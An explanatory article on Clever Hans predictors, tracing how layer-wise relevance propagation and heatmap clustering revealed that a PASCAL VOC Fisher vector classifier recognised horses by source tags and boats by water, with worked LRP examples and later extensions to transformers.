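# Clever Hans predictors: how relevance propagation and clustering of explanations exposed them

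## What is a Clever Hans predictor, and why does a test score not reveal it?

A Clever Hans predictor is a machine-learning model that gives right answers by using a cue that merely accompanies the right answer in its data. An image classifier might label photographs as horses because many horse photographs in its collection carry the same printed credit in the corner. On a standard test, such a model can score as well as one that has learned what horses look like. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) have exposed models of this kind. LRP traces a single decision back to the pixels behind it, and SpRAy sorts many such traces into groups. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, took the name from psychology, where it comes from a horse called Clever Hans.

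Hans was a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher who exhibited him in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans answered sums by tapping a forefoot, and he also appeared to read, spell, keep track of the calendar and name musical notes. In September 1904, thirteen men, including the psychologist Carl Stumpf, examined the case and found no trickery. They had only tried to find out whether anyone was helping Hans on purpose, but much of the public took their finding to mean that he could think. Hans also answered strangers while his owner was away, which helped his reputation.

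Stumpf's co-worker Oskar Pfungst then settled the matter with experiments, which he reported in *Clever Hans* (1911), the English version of his 1907 book. He alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present knew it. When Hans was shown a number on a card, he tapped the right number in 98 percent of 42 trials if the questioner had seen the card, and in 8 percent of 49 trials if the questioner had not. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the two men repeated the problems knowing the sums, he got 29 of 31 right.

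So the answers were somehow coming from the questioner. Tests with large blinders showed that Hans needed to see the questioner. He was right in 89 percent of 56 trials when he could and in 2 of 35 when he could not. Pfungst watched von Osten closely and spotted the signals. After posing a problem, a questioner leaned forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up, barely visibly, and Hans stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by giving the signals deliberately. When he asked for 3 plus 4 but held still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14.

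Hans had learned a rule that worked in the conditions where he performed. The questioner's head movement reliably indicated the answer whenever the questioner knew it, and at exhibitions the questioner nearly always did. More demonstrations or more questioners would not have uncovered the problem, because every questioner with whom Hans succeeded gave the same cue.

### Training data, test data and the PASCAL VOC photographs

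A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a score for each possible label. Its decision rule comes from training rather than being written by hand. Developers start with a general formula containing many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure tunes those numbers until the scores fit the training data, a set of examples with known labels. The developers then measure performance on the test data, which are labelled examples that the procedure never used. A benchmark is a public set of such data with an agreed scoring method, so that different groups can compare their models.

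Researchers found the best-known Clever Hans predictor on the PASCAL VOC 2007 benchmark. The benchmark contains 9,963 photographs, in which annotators marked 24,640 objects from 20 classes, including aeroplanes, bottles, sheep and sofas. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2007 (VOC2007) Development Kit* (Everingham and Winn, 2007) describes an even split between training and test images, with each class about equally common in both. Horses appear in 287 of the 5,011 training images and in 274 of the 4,952 test images.

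In *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues describe how they tried to keep bias out of their image collection. They retrieved 500,000 pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr by keyword, reasoning that ordinary people's snapshots would not favour any particular recognition method. Software picked the images, so researchers' preferences could not affect the selection, and the organisers removed near-duplicates. They did find one small bias, an excess of Christmas trees, because they ran the searches in January and Flickr returned recent pictures first.

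About a fifth of the horse photographs carried a source tag, a line of text naming the picture's origin. According to Lapuschkin and colleagues, these tags had gone unnoticed. Such a tag is an artifact, meaning a feature of the data or its processing that does not belong to the thing a model should recognise.

The scoring rule matters for what comes next. For each class, a classifier ranks all test images by its confidence that the class is present. At any point down the list, precision is the share of images so far that really do contain a horse (say), and recall is the share of all horse images that have turned up so far. The benchmark's main measure, average precision, takes the precision at eleven evenly spaced levels of recall and averages them:

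AP = (1/11) × [p(0) + p(0.1) + … + p(1)]

Here p(r) is the best precision the classifier achieves at recall r or beyond. A perfect ranking scores 100 percent.

### Why the test images share the flaw

If an artifact occurs mostly with one label in a pool of photographs, a random split will put it in both the training and test sets, in roughly the same proportion and mostly with the same label. A rule that uses the artifact reduces errors during training, so training pushes the model towards that rule. The rule also reduces errors on the test set, because the artifact occurs with the same label there.

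Suppose a tag appears on exactly a fifth of the 274 horse images in the VOC test set and on no other images. A detector that ranks every tagged image first and shuffles the rest would have perfect precision until it had found a fifth of the horses, which covers three of the eleven recall levels. Its precision would then drop sharply, but the average over all eleven levels would still be about 33 percent, compared with typically well under 10 percent for a fully shuffled list. The detector would reach this score with no information about horses. A real model would combine the tag with some knowledge of legs and manes, and its score would not reveal how much each contributed.

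Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, built a toy version of the problem. They trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around, so it had learned position.

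Nothing in the training pictures identified shape as the intended rule. Testing the network on more pictures with the same layout could not have shown the researchers which rule it was following, since all three rules give the same answers on them. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule like the network's a shortcut. It works on the benchmark because of a spurious correlation and fails on data without that correlation. They add that collecting more data does not solve the problem, because very large datasets also have systematic biases.

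Moving the stars, like keeping the questioner ignorant of the answer, breaks the link between the cue and the correct answer. Performance then shows whether the network or the horse was relying on the cue. But someone has to suspect the cue first. Pfungst had a questioner to watch and only a few senses to rule out, and the stars-and-moons pattern was simple enough to see at a glance. A collection of ten thousand photographs gives no such short list of possible cues, and hardly anyone looks through all of it.

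### Overfitting, backdoors and adversarial examples

Clever Hans predictors are easy to confuse with other failures in machine learning, the most familiar of which is overfitting. A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training examples that do not recur in the test examples, in the extreme case by memorising individual pictures. It then does well in training and badly on the test, which is how developers find out. A related abuse occurred in the 2005 VOC contest, when the test labels were available and some entrants tried many settings on the test set and reported only the best. The organisers later guarded against this by withholding the test labels until the contest was over. That does not help against a tag that appears in both the training and test images.

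Lapuschkin and colleagues write that their horse classifier had "overfitted" the VOC dataset, using the word loosely and in quotation marks. They mean that the model fitted the whole dataset, including the test images, at the expense of performance on images from outside it. It had not overfitted in the ordinary sense, since its test score was excellent.

To create a backdoor, an attacker adds a trigger, such as a grey pixel at a fixed spot, to training images from several classes and changes all their labels to one target class. The model then returns the target label whenever the trigger appears, whatever else is in the picture. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, contrast this with Clever Hans artifacts, which arise naturally, correlate with only one class or a few, and sit beside valid evidence for the correct label. A clean test set reveals neither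 fault, because its images lack the backdoor trigger but contain the Clever Hans artifact, which the model can still use to predict the correct label.

Anders and colleagues also tried to detect Clever Hans artifacts and backdoors with the same method. They made two versions of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, using a grey patch three pixels square. In one version, they put the patch on a quarter of the airplane images to imitate a natural artifact. In the other, they put it on a tenth of all images and relabelled those as airplanes to create a backdoor. They trained a network on each version and then applied a detector from the backdoor literature, which takes the network's internal activations for every image labelled "airplane", finds the direction in which they vary most, and flags the images furthest out along it. The detector separated the backdoored images perfectly,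 with an area under the curve of 1.0, where 0.5 is guessing, but it scored barely above 0.5 for the Clever Hans patch.

The likely reason is that a frog labeled "airplane" looks odd among airplanes, while an airplane with a small grey patch is still an airplane. Another possibility is that the network made little use of the patch because it could rely on the airplane itself, which would have left little to detect. Anders and colleagues point out that the network did not strictly need such a patch for a correct prediction. The experiment is good evidence that the two problems differ, but weaker evidence about how hard it is to find an artifact that a model relies on heavily.

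Adversarial examples are less closely related to Clever Hans predictors. They are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model err. Anders and colleagues describe each alteration as targeting one input and having no effect on others, whereas a Clever Hans cue works across many images. On the benchmark, the cue mostly produces correct answers, so there are few errors to notice.

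### Which cues count as illegitimate?

All of this assumes that reading a source tag is the wrong way to find a horse, which the official VOC task does not rule out. Everingham and Winn ask entrants to predict whether a test image contains at least one object of a given class, and don't say which parts of the image a method may use. The objection to the tag therefore depends on the purpose of the contest, which was to recognise objects in realistic scenes. A program meant to sort photographs by agency should use the tag and ignore the horse.

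Statistics calls a correlation spurious when it is not causal. This criterion seems more objective, but Bell and Wang (2024) show in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* why it does not settle the question. The moon drives both the tides and the brightness of the night, so the two correlate although neither causes the other. Someone who predicted tides from moonlight might still do reasonably well, because this spurious correlation is stable.

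Bell and Wang read 65 machine-learning papers on the subject and found very few that relied on a causal definition. Researchers objected to a correlation on four other grounds: it was irrelevant to the task, it would not hold on new data, a human would not use it, or it could do harm. Sometimes all four objections apply, as with a pneumonia detector that had learned to spot the metal token that technicians place on a patient before an X-ray. Both the token's position and the prevalence of pneumonia varied between hospitals.

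Using grass to recognise cows is a less clear case. Cows do mostly stand on grass, and people also recognise things faster in their usual surroundings, but the cue fails for a cow on a beach. Developers also don't always want a model to judge as people do. Geirhos and colleagues note that in medicine they may want a system that improves on people. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature, and Anders and colleagues accept that the line between an artifact and a harmless feature often depends on expert knowledge and on what people expect of the model.

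Of the four objections, failure on new data is the easiest to check, because an experimenter can remove the cue and measure how performance changes. Relying on the source tag is a flaw on almost any view, since people who want a horse detector don't want it to depend on captions. Whether relying on grass is a flaw depends on where the cows will be, so a developer would have to specify that first.

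## How does layer-wise relevance propagation trace a decision back to pixels?

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the score a model gives an image among the image's pixels. Each pixel's share is its relevance. Positive relevance means the pixel counted towards the label, and negative relevance means it counted against it. Ideally, the shares add up to the score. Researchers colour the pixels by relevance to make a heatmap. If a horse classifier relies on a source tag, the heatmap should highlight the corner with the tag.

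Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced the method. They assumed a classifier whose score f(x) for an image x is above zero if it detects the object and below zero if it does not. For an image with V pixels, they looked for relevances such that

f(x) = R(1) + R(2) + … + R(V)

Tracing a decision back to pixels is easy when the model is a weighted sum of pixels, since each pixel's term is its contribution to the output. A neural network is more complicated, so LRP works backward one layer at a time, from the output to the pixels.

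The layers consist of small units called neurons. Neuron j takes the outputs a(i) of the neurons below it, multiplies each by a weight w(i,j) and adds up the products, together with a constant called the bias. It then applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. The most common one, ReLU, leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. Write z(i,j) = a(i) × w(i,j) for the contribution of neuron i, and z(j) for the whole sum. If neuron j has relevance R(j), the basic rule passes this much of it down to neuron i:

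R(i←j) = R(j) × z(i,j) / z(j)

An input that supplied a third of a neuron's sum gets a third of that neuron's relevance. Most neurons feed several others, and a neuron's relevance is the total it receives from all of them. Relevance passes unchanged through the non-linear function, because that function has only one input and one output.

Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, compare this with Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, because the relevance that flows into a neuron also flows out. The exception is the share due to the bias. If the bias supplied a quarter of z(j), it keeps a quarter of the relevance R(j), unless the user spreads that quarter over the inputs.

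### A worked example, and how LRP differs from the gradient

Take a toy horse detector with three inputs, shape, grass and tag, all equal to 1. It has two hidden neurons and no biases:

h1 = ReLU(shape + 0.5 × grass) = 1.5

h2 = ReLU(2 × tag) = 2

output = h1 + 2 × h2 = 5.5

The output starts with a relevance equal to its score, 5.5. h1 contributed 1.5 of this and h2 contributed 4, so those are their relevances. One layer down, shape supplied two thirds of the sum in h1, so it gets 1 and grass gets the other 0.5. The tag is the only input to h2, so it gets all 4. The three relevances add up to 5.5, and nearly three quarters of the score came from the tag. Without the tag, the output would be 1.5.

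Sensitivity analysis, an older way to explain a decision, uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output rises when one input rises slightly. In this example the gradient is 4 for the tag, 1 for shape and 0.5 for grass, so both methods rank the tag first. If the tag fades to 0.1, the output drops to 1.9. LRP then gives the tag 0.4, the amount it contributed to the output, and gives shape 1. The gradient is still 4 for the tag and 1 for shape, because a small increase in the tag would still raise the output more than an equal increase in any other input.

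The gradient shows how changing each pixel would change the score, while layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) shows how much each pixel contributed to it. Researchers therefore need LRP to find out whether a model recognised a particular horse by its tag. The gradient is useful for showing that the detector is sensitive to tags, even in a picture that barely has one.

Lapuschkin and colleagues saw the difference between gradient maps and LRP maps in networks that played Breakout, an Atari game where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The gradient maps were strongest near the ball rather than on it, in places where the ball's presence would have most changed the network's predicted points. The LRP maps also highlighted the tunnels that the trained networks dug through the wall, which the gradient maps did not.

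An input's relevance can differ from the effect of removing it. The two agree in the toy detector, because the tag acts on its own, but they differ when one cue can stand in for another. Many image networks contain max-pooling units, which pass on only the largest of their inputs, and Lapuschkin and colleagues gave all of such a unit's relevance to that input. Suppose a unit takes the larger of shape = 0.9 and tag = 1. The tag gets all the relevance, yet deleting it would lower the output by only 0.1. This is a good reason to follow up a suspicious heatmap with an intervention test, which adds, removes or alters the cue and measures how the output changes.

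### Why there are several propagation rules

A decomposition can add up to the score and still be misleading. Suppose two features contribute 3 and −1 to a score of 2. Dividing the 2 in proportion to their absolute values gives 1.5 and 0.5. The total is right, but the second feature now seems to support the label when it counted against it. Bach and colleagues used a counterexample of this kind to show that conservation, the requirement that relevances add up to the score, is not enough. They defined LRP as a set of constraints that many formulas can satisfy, so the user has to choose one.

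The basic rule gets the signs right but has two other weaknesses. First, it sometimes divides by very small numbers. If contributions of 10 and −9.9 nearly cancel in a neuron with relevance 1, the rule assigns them relevances of 100 and −99. Second, it can be noisy. Samek and colleagues show that in a ReLU network without biases, using the basic rule in every layer gives exactly the input multiplied by its gradient. In the toy detector, for example, the faded tag got 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. In deep networks the gradient is erratic. When they ran successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell through the image network VGG-16, the gradient changed much more quickly than the score for "barbell" did, and a heatmap made from that gradient would have the same noise.

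Other rules handle these problems differently. The table applies each rule to a neuron with relevance 3 and no bias. The neuron's inputs are 1.5, 1 and 1, with weights 2, 1 and −1, so the contributions are 3, 1 and −1. The last column lists where Lapuschkin and colleagues used each rule in their 2019 study.

| Rule | Basis for dividing relevance | Relevance of the three inputs | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
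| Basic | Contribution | 3, 1, −1 | Fisher vector classifier: score to vector |
| Epsilon (ε = 1) | Contribution, with a larger denominator | 2.25, 0.75, −0.75 | Fisher vector classifier: vector to local descriptors |
| Alpha-beta (α = 2, β = −1) | Positive and negative contributions separately | 4.5, 1.5, −3 | Deep image network |
| Alpha-beta (α = 1, β = 0) | Positive contributions only | 2.25, 0.75, 0 | Atari agents, above the lowest layer |
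| w-squared | Squared weight | 2, 0.5, 0.5 | Atari agents, lowest layer |
| Flat | Equal shares | 1, 1, 1 | Fisher vector classifier: local descriptors to pixels |

The epsilon rule keeps the denominator away from zero by adding a constant ε with the same sign as z(j). With ε = 1, the neuron whose inputs nearly cancelled passes back about 9.1 and −9 instead of 100 and −99. But ε also absorbs relevance, much as a bias does. In the table, only 2.25 of the original 3 reaches the inputs.

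The alpha-beta rule avoids the cancelling altogether by handling positive contributions (z⁺) and negative ones (z⁻) separately:

R(i←j) = R(j) × [α × z⁺(i,j) / z⁺(j) + β × z⁻(i,j) / z⁻(j)], where α + β = 1

The choice of α and β determines how much counter-evidence a heatmap shows. For the deep image network, Lapuschkin and colleagues chose α = 2 and β = −1 (written as β = 1 in some papers, which put a minus sign in front of β). They considered this a good fit for ReLU networks, where hidden neurons never output negative values, so a positive weight always excites the next neuron and a negative weight always inhibits it. For the Atari agents they chose α = 1 and β = 0, which drops negative contributions, so those heatmaps can show only what supported a move.

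The w-squared rule uses only the weights, not the input values. Explaining the Atari agents' decisions required this rule because the games have black backgrounds, which the network receives as zeros. A zero adds nothing to any sum, so a rule based on contributions would assign no relevance to the background, even if the empty space mattered to the decision. The flat rule doesn't use the weights either, and is useful where a model has no separate weight for each pixel.

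The third input in the table receives a relevance score from −3 to 1 depending on the rule, so a heatmap is hard to interpret without knowing which rule produced it. Researchers disagree about how faithfully such heatmaps reflect the model.

Deep Taylor decomposition gives some of these rules a mathematical justification. A Taylor approximation replaces a complicated function with a linear one that matches it near a chosen point. If that point is a root, meaning an input with a score of zero, the approximation divides an image's score among its pixels. Each pixel's share is the gradient at the root multiplied by the difference between the pixel's value in the image and its value at the root. It is hard to find a useful root for a whole network, because the nearest one may look identical to the original image, and comparing the two would explain nothing. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore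 makes the approximation at each neuron separately, where simple algebra supplies a root. Samek and colleagues show that the basic rule amounts to one such step, as does the newer gamma rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions and so produces smoother heatmaps.

LRP is also fast, since it needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. In Samek and colleagues' benchmark, it produced 204 explanations a second for VGG-16. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path leading to the image, produced 5.8 a second. Occlusion, which covers one patch of the image after another and records how the score changes, produced 2.4. The difference matters mainly to someone who wants a heatmap for every image in a dataset.

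### Fisher vector classifiers

The classifier that relied on source tags was a Fisher vector classifier, a type of image classifier that predates deep learning and does not use a neural network. It first computes local descriptors, which are lists of numbers summarising the edges in small overlapping patches of the picture. It then compares each descriptor with 256 typical patterns from the training images and averages the deviations, once over the whole picture and once over each of seven parts. This gives a single vector of roughly 330,000 numbers. After some rescaling, a linear support vector machine multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get the score.

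Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, extended LRP to these classifiers by working backward through the same steps. The last step is a weighted sum, so the basic rule divides the score exactly among the vector's entries. Each entry gets its weight times its value, plus an equal share of the bias.

The step from the vector to the local descriptors is harder, because descriptors can raise or lower an entry and may nearly cancel out. The team used the epsilon rule for this step. To compare versions, they overwrote the most relevant parts of each image first and measured how quickly the score fell. ε = 100 worked best, so they used it for the rest of the study. This value breaks the conservation of relevance, so although their heatmaps show which regions mattered most, the relevances need not add up to the score.

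The final step, from descriptors to pixels, makes the heatmaps coarse. A descriptor counts the edges in each part of its patch without recording which pixels they came from. The team had no basis for a finer division, so they used the flat rule and gave every pixel in the patch an equal share. The patches in the VOC classifier were 16 to 40 pixels wide, so its heatmaps are blurrier than those of a deep network, in which weighted connections lead back to individual pixels.

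The paper that introduced LRP has a clear example of this blurring. Bach and colleagues trained a related type of classifier to detect polygons in pictures that could also contain circles. Relevance was positive around the polygons, slightly negative around the circles and close to zero elsewhere, as one would hope. But it also spilled over the edges of the shapes, because each descriptor covered a patch up to 36 pixels wide.

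### Concepts and transformers

The backward pass assigns a relevance to every hidden neuron before it reaches the pixels, but an ordinary heatmap leaves these values out. Concept relevance propagation, a 2023 extension of LRP, restricts the backward pass to chosen neurons, so the heatmap shows only the part of the score that went through them. In the toy detector, the explanation for h1 would be 1 for shape and 0.5 for grass, and the explanation for h2 would be 4 for the tag. In a real network, researchers infer what a neuron represents from the inputs that activate it most. They can then see both where a relevant region is and what the network was responding to there.

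Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, required new rules. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its attention layers mix information between them. The basic rule assumes that the weights in a sum are fixed, but a transformer uses a function called softmax to compute new mixing proportions for every input. Each contribution is therefore a product of two quantities that both depend on the input. Normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers between steps, are also a problem for the basic rule.

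Ali, Schnake and colleagues, in *XAI for Transformers* (2022), identified attention and normalisation as the main reasons why gradient-based explanations of transformers were unreliable. They treated the attention proportions as constants during the backward pass, which makes the calculation more stable but leaves out how the model arrived at those proportions. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, in *AttnLRP* (2024), added rules for the missing part. When two quantities are multiplied, each gets half the relevance. The softmax rule assigns some relevance to a bias term, because softmax produces equal proportions, rather than zeros, when all its inputs are zero. For normalisation they kept the 2022 solution, in which relevance passes through unchanged. Approximating normalisation at the actual input would have lost about 99 percent of the relevance.

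To test AttnLRP, they removed the most relevant parts of an input first, then repeated the test with the least relevant parts first. They measured the gap between the two curves of model confidence, where a larger gap is better. For next-word prediction on Wikipedia text with LLaMa 2-7b, AttnLRP scored 10.93, the 2022 method 7.85, and input times gradient 0.18. On an image transformer, AttnLRP scored 6.19 and the 2022 method 2.53, but nearly all of that gain came from the gamma rule, because the 2022 method reached 6.06 when they added the rule to it.

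The new rules helped most in Mixtral 8x7b, a language model that sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. In a question-answering test, the token with the highest relevance was part of the correct answer 96 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the 2022 method. The best alternative, which combines gradients with attention, reached 91 percent.

Achtibat and colleagues also used relevance to find influential neurons in Phi-1.5, a small language model. The model completed a sentence about where ice bears live with "Arctic", and one neuron with high relevance to that answer was active on text about cold temperatures. The researchers switched it off and strongly amplified another neuron they had linked to sweets. The model then placed ice bears in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". Because both neurons were changed at once, this is better evidence of what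 the sweets neuron can do than of how much the original answer depended on the cold neuron.

### Recent extensions and uses

Much of the later work has filled gaps in these methods. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early transformer versions of LRP did not pass relevance through the multilayer perceptron blocks, the other main part of a transformer besides attention. *Revisiting LRP* (NeurIPS 2025) notes that existing versions failed to conserve relevance because they ignored positional encoding, the information about where each token stands in the sequence.

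New types of model have also needed new rules. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) adapted LRP to Mamba models, an alternative to transformers that handles long sequences efficiently. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents a version of LRP intended to make such adaptations unnecessary. It works backwards, one operation at a time, through the graph of elementary operations that deep-learning software already records to compute gradients.

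Researchers now use LRP for much more than image heatmaps. LXT, the software library for AttnLRP, helps them label individual neurons in language models and the features of sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split a model's activity into parts that are easier to interpret. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) scores how much each input matters to a forecasting transformer by averaging the size of the input's LRP relevance over many samples. This score is a fast substitute for the average squared gradient, although the faded tag showed that relevance and gradient can rank inputs differently. The substitution seems reasonable if all the inputs have values of similar size, but an input with small values could rank too low.

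LRP is still used to find Clever Hans predictors. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, clustered LRP heatmaps with SpRAy to sort images by whether they contained a misleading cue. Many methods for correcting a model need images labeled this way, which practitioners rarely have. But the clustering worked poorly when the cues were complex or when very few images broke the usual pairing of cue and class.

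## How was a horse classifier found to rely on a source tag?

Bach and colleagues exposed the horse classifier while studying how much image classifiers use context, meaning everything in a picture apart from the object itself. People at the VOC workshops had speculated about this, but nobody could see which parts of a picture a classifier was using. In December 2015 the team released *Analyzing Classifiers*, which compared the heatmaps of a Fisher vector classifier with those of a deep neural network. The first author, Sebastian Bach, has since published as Sebastian Lapuschkin, and Lapuschkin and colleagues returned to the case in 2019 with further tests.

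### Two models with nearly the same score

The Fisher vector model consisted of twenty detectors, one for each VOC class. It worked on greyscale pictures with sides of at most 480 pixels. It summarised three strips and four quarters of each picture separately, a scheme known as a spatial pyramid. The team trained it on the VOC 2007 training images.

For the deep network, the team started from CaffeNet, a freely available model already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They replaced its 1,000 outputs with 20 and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on photographs from the 2012 edition of VOC rather than the 2007 edition. They shrank each photograph until its longer side was 256 pixels, padded it to a square by repeating its edge pixels, and cut out five overlapping crops. Adding mirrored copies brought the total to 115,300 training pictures. VOC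 annotators had drawn a rectangle, or bounding box, around every object, but the team did not use these boxes in training because they wanted the network to be free to use the background.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested both models on the VOC 2007 test set. The network did much better overall, with a mean average precision of 72.12 percent, compared with 59.99 percent for the Fisher vector model. On horses, their scores were almost equal, at 81.60 and 80.45 percent, and the researchers report no statistically significant difference.

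In hindsight, the Fisher vector model's horse score looks oddly high. Its next-best animal was the cat, at 59.92 percent, and it scored below 50 on birds, cows, dogs and sheep. The network did about as well on cats and birds as on horses. But a class can also score well because its pictures are easy to classify, so the scores alone would not have justified concluding that the model relied on a source tag.

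### What the heatmaps showed

The team first saw in the sheep images how differently the models worked. The Fisher vector model responded mainly to the texture of the wool and partly to the grass, and it treated a human face in the picture as evidence against a sheep. The network's relevance was concentrated along the animal's outline. Their scores on sheep also differed widely, at 49.58 percent for the Fisher vector model and 74.04 percent for the network.

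For horses, the heatmaps differed even more, although the scores did not. In one photograph, the Fisher vector model's heatmap had almost all its relevance in the bottom left corner, where the researchers found a source tag when they looked closely. The network's heatmap for the same photograph highlighted the horse and rider.

A single heatmap could be unrepresentative, so the team also averaged heatmaps over a random sample of images from the horse class. The average heatmap for the Fisher vector classifier was strongest along the bottom of the image and in the bottom left corner, while the neural network's was strongest around the centre, where the horse usually is.

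Lapuschkin and colleagues later found similar tags at the bottom or bottom left of about a fifth of the horse images, all from one horse-themed picture collection on the web. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) traces the problem to the automatic collection of VOC images from Flickr, where horse photographs very often carried a copyright watermark.

### Editing the tag out and pasting it in

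To test whether the Fisher vector model relied on the source tag, the researchers edited the tag out of a horse photograph and ran both models again. The Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse. The strong relevance in the corner of its heatmap disappeared and the rest stayed the same, so the model had not switched to using the animal instead. The network's output and heatmap barely changed. A second horse photograph gave the same result for the Fisher vector model.

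Lapuschkin and colleagues also tried the reverse. They made a picture of a Ferrari on a green meadow, which the horse detector correctly rejected. When they added the source tag, the detector classified the picture as a horse. They describe this as the prediction changing from "car" to "horse". But the twenty detectors work separately, so the test mainly shows that the tag switched the horse detector on. The car detector's output may or may not have changed. The meadow may have brought the horse detector's score close to the threshold, but it was in both versions, so the tag made the difference.

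Removing the tag showed that the model needed it to recognise those particular horses, and adding it showed that the model could report a horse when none was there. Pfungst had tested Hans in much the same way, first hiding the questioner and then giving the signals on purpose.

These edits involved only a few pictures. To test the whole class, Lapuschkin and colleagues divided the unedited horse test images into those with the tag and those without. The Fisher vector model recognized horses in a considerably larger share of the tagged images, while the network did about equally well on both groups. The tagged images come from one source, so other similarities among them might explain the Fisher vector model's results. But if they were simply easier to classify, the network should have done better on them too.

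The same analysis shows how such a comparison can mislead. Both models did better on horse pictures that contained a hurdle. The heatmaps confirmed that the Fisher vector model was using the hurdle, but the network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and the rider's knees. People at shows often photograph horses head-on in mid-jump, and the network was good at recognising that pose, so the hurdle itself contributed little to its success.

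How much of the model's overall score depended on the tag is less clear. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) predicts that removing the tags from the test images would significantly lower the Fisher vector model's accuracy and leave the network's unaffected. The direction is hard to doubt, but the tag cannot account for everything. Even if the model's precision was perfect at the three recall levels that the tagged horses could cover, it must have averaged about 73 percent at the other eight to reach its score:

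(11 × 80.45 − 3 × 100) / 8 ≈ 73

To do that, it must also have found many horses in images without the tag, using riders, hurdles and whatever it had learned about the animals. Lapuschkin and colleagues write that the classifier would probably fail to detect horses in real-world data. That seems right for horses it recognised only by the tag, and perhaps for many others in unfamiliar surroundings, but these tests don't show that it would fail on all horses.

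### Boats, water and a shipwreck

The Fisher vector model similarly relied on water to recognize boats. It scored 70.88 percent on them, not far behind the network's 77.20, but its heatmaps put most of the relevance on the water below the boat. The boat itself often counted against the label, with sails and hulls receiving negative relevance where they crossed the horizon or hid the water. A person blocking the view of the water also received negative relevance, even though people appear in almost a third of the boat images. In contrast, the network's relevance followed the boats closely.

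In 2015 Bach and colleagues predicted that the Fisher vector model would do much worse on boats out of the water. The 2019 paper includes one such case, a photograph of a shipwreck on land. In the network, the outline of the wreck still counted as evidence for a boat. In the Fisher vector model, the picture produced strong evidence against a boat, and the model labelled it "aeroplane". It may have used that label because its aeroplane detector relied partly on open sky in the upper corners of a picture.

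The shipwreck is weaker evidence than the edited horse photographs because a wreck on land differs from an ordinary boat picture in many ways, including the ship's condition, while removing a tag changes one small detail. But the shipwreck result is consistent with the heatmaps, which showed reliance on water in almost every boat image.

Water is also a more defensible cue for boats than a tag is, much as grass is for cows. A model that relies on water will still work in many places, but it will fail on boats in a boatyard and could wrongly detect a boat on an empty lake.

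### Measuring context across all twenty classes

To go beyond individual heatmaps, Bach and colleagues defined an outside-to-inside relevance ratio:

μ = (average relevance per pixel outside the bounding boxes) / (average relevance per pixel inside them)

The team calculated μ from positive relevance only and averaged it over all test images of a class. A value of 0 means that all the evidence for the label lies inside the boxes, and a value of 1 means that a background pixel counts as much as an object pixel.

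The ratio compares averages, not totals, so a value well below 1 can still mean heavy use of the background. If the box covers a quarter of the picture and the ratio is 0.4, the background holds 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3 units of relevance and the box holds 0.25. More than half of the relevance therefore lies outside the box.

The table lists the ratios for seven classes from the 2016 conference version of *Analyzing Classifiers*, along with the average precision in percent.

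| Class | Fisher vector: precision | Network: precision | Fisher vector: ratio | Network: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 70.88 | 77.20 | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| Aeroplane | 79.08 | 88.08 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Bird | 45.90 | 80.77 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Chair | 51.92 | 51.04 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Sheep | 49.58 | 74.04 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Car | 80.96 | 86.30 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
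| Mean of all 20 classes | 59.99 | 72.12 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

On average, the Fisher vector model used more context than the network, as Bach and colleagues concluded. Boats, aeroplanes and birds, which tend to appear against water or sky, account for about three quarters of the gap between the two means. The network used more context in eight of the twenty classes. It used a lot for chairs, sofas and dining tables, which often appear together in cluttered indoor scenes, so a table is evidence for a chair. The paper's conclusion that deep networks ignore context is too strong for these classes.

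The ratio would not have exposed the source tag. Horse had only the eighth-highest ratio among the Fisher vector model's classes, at 0.40, behind sofas and potted plants. The tag covers few pixels and appears in a fifth of the images, so averaging over the whole background and then over the whole class dilutes its relevance. A low ratio doesn't rule out a shortcut either. The network's ratio was lowest for aeroplanes, but Lapuschkin and colleagues later found that it was using the padding at the edge of the picture for this class.

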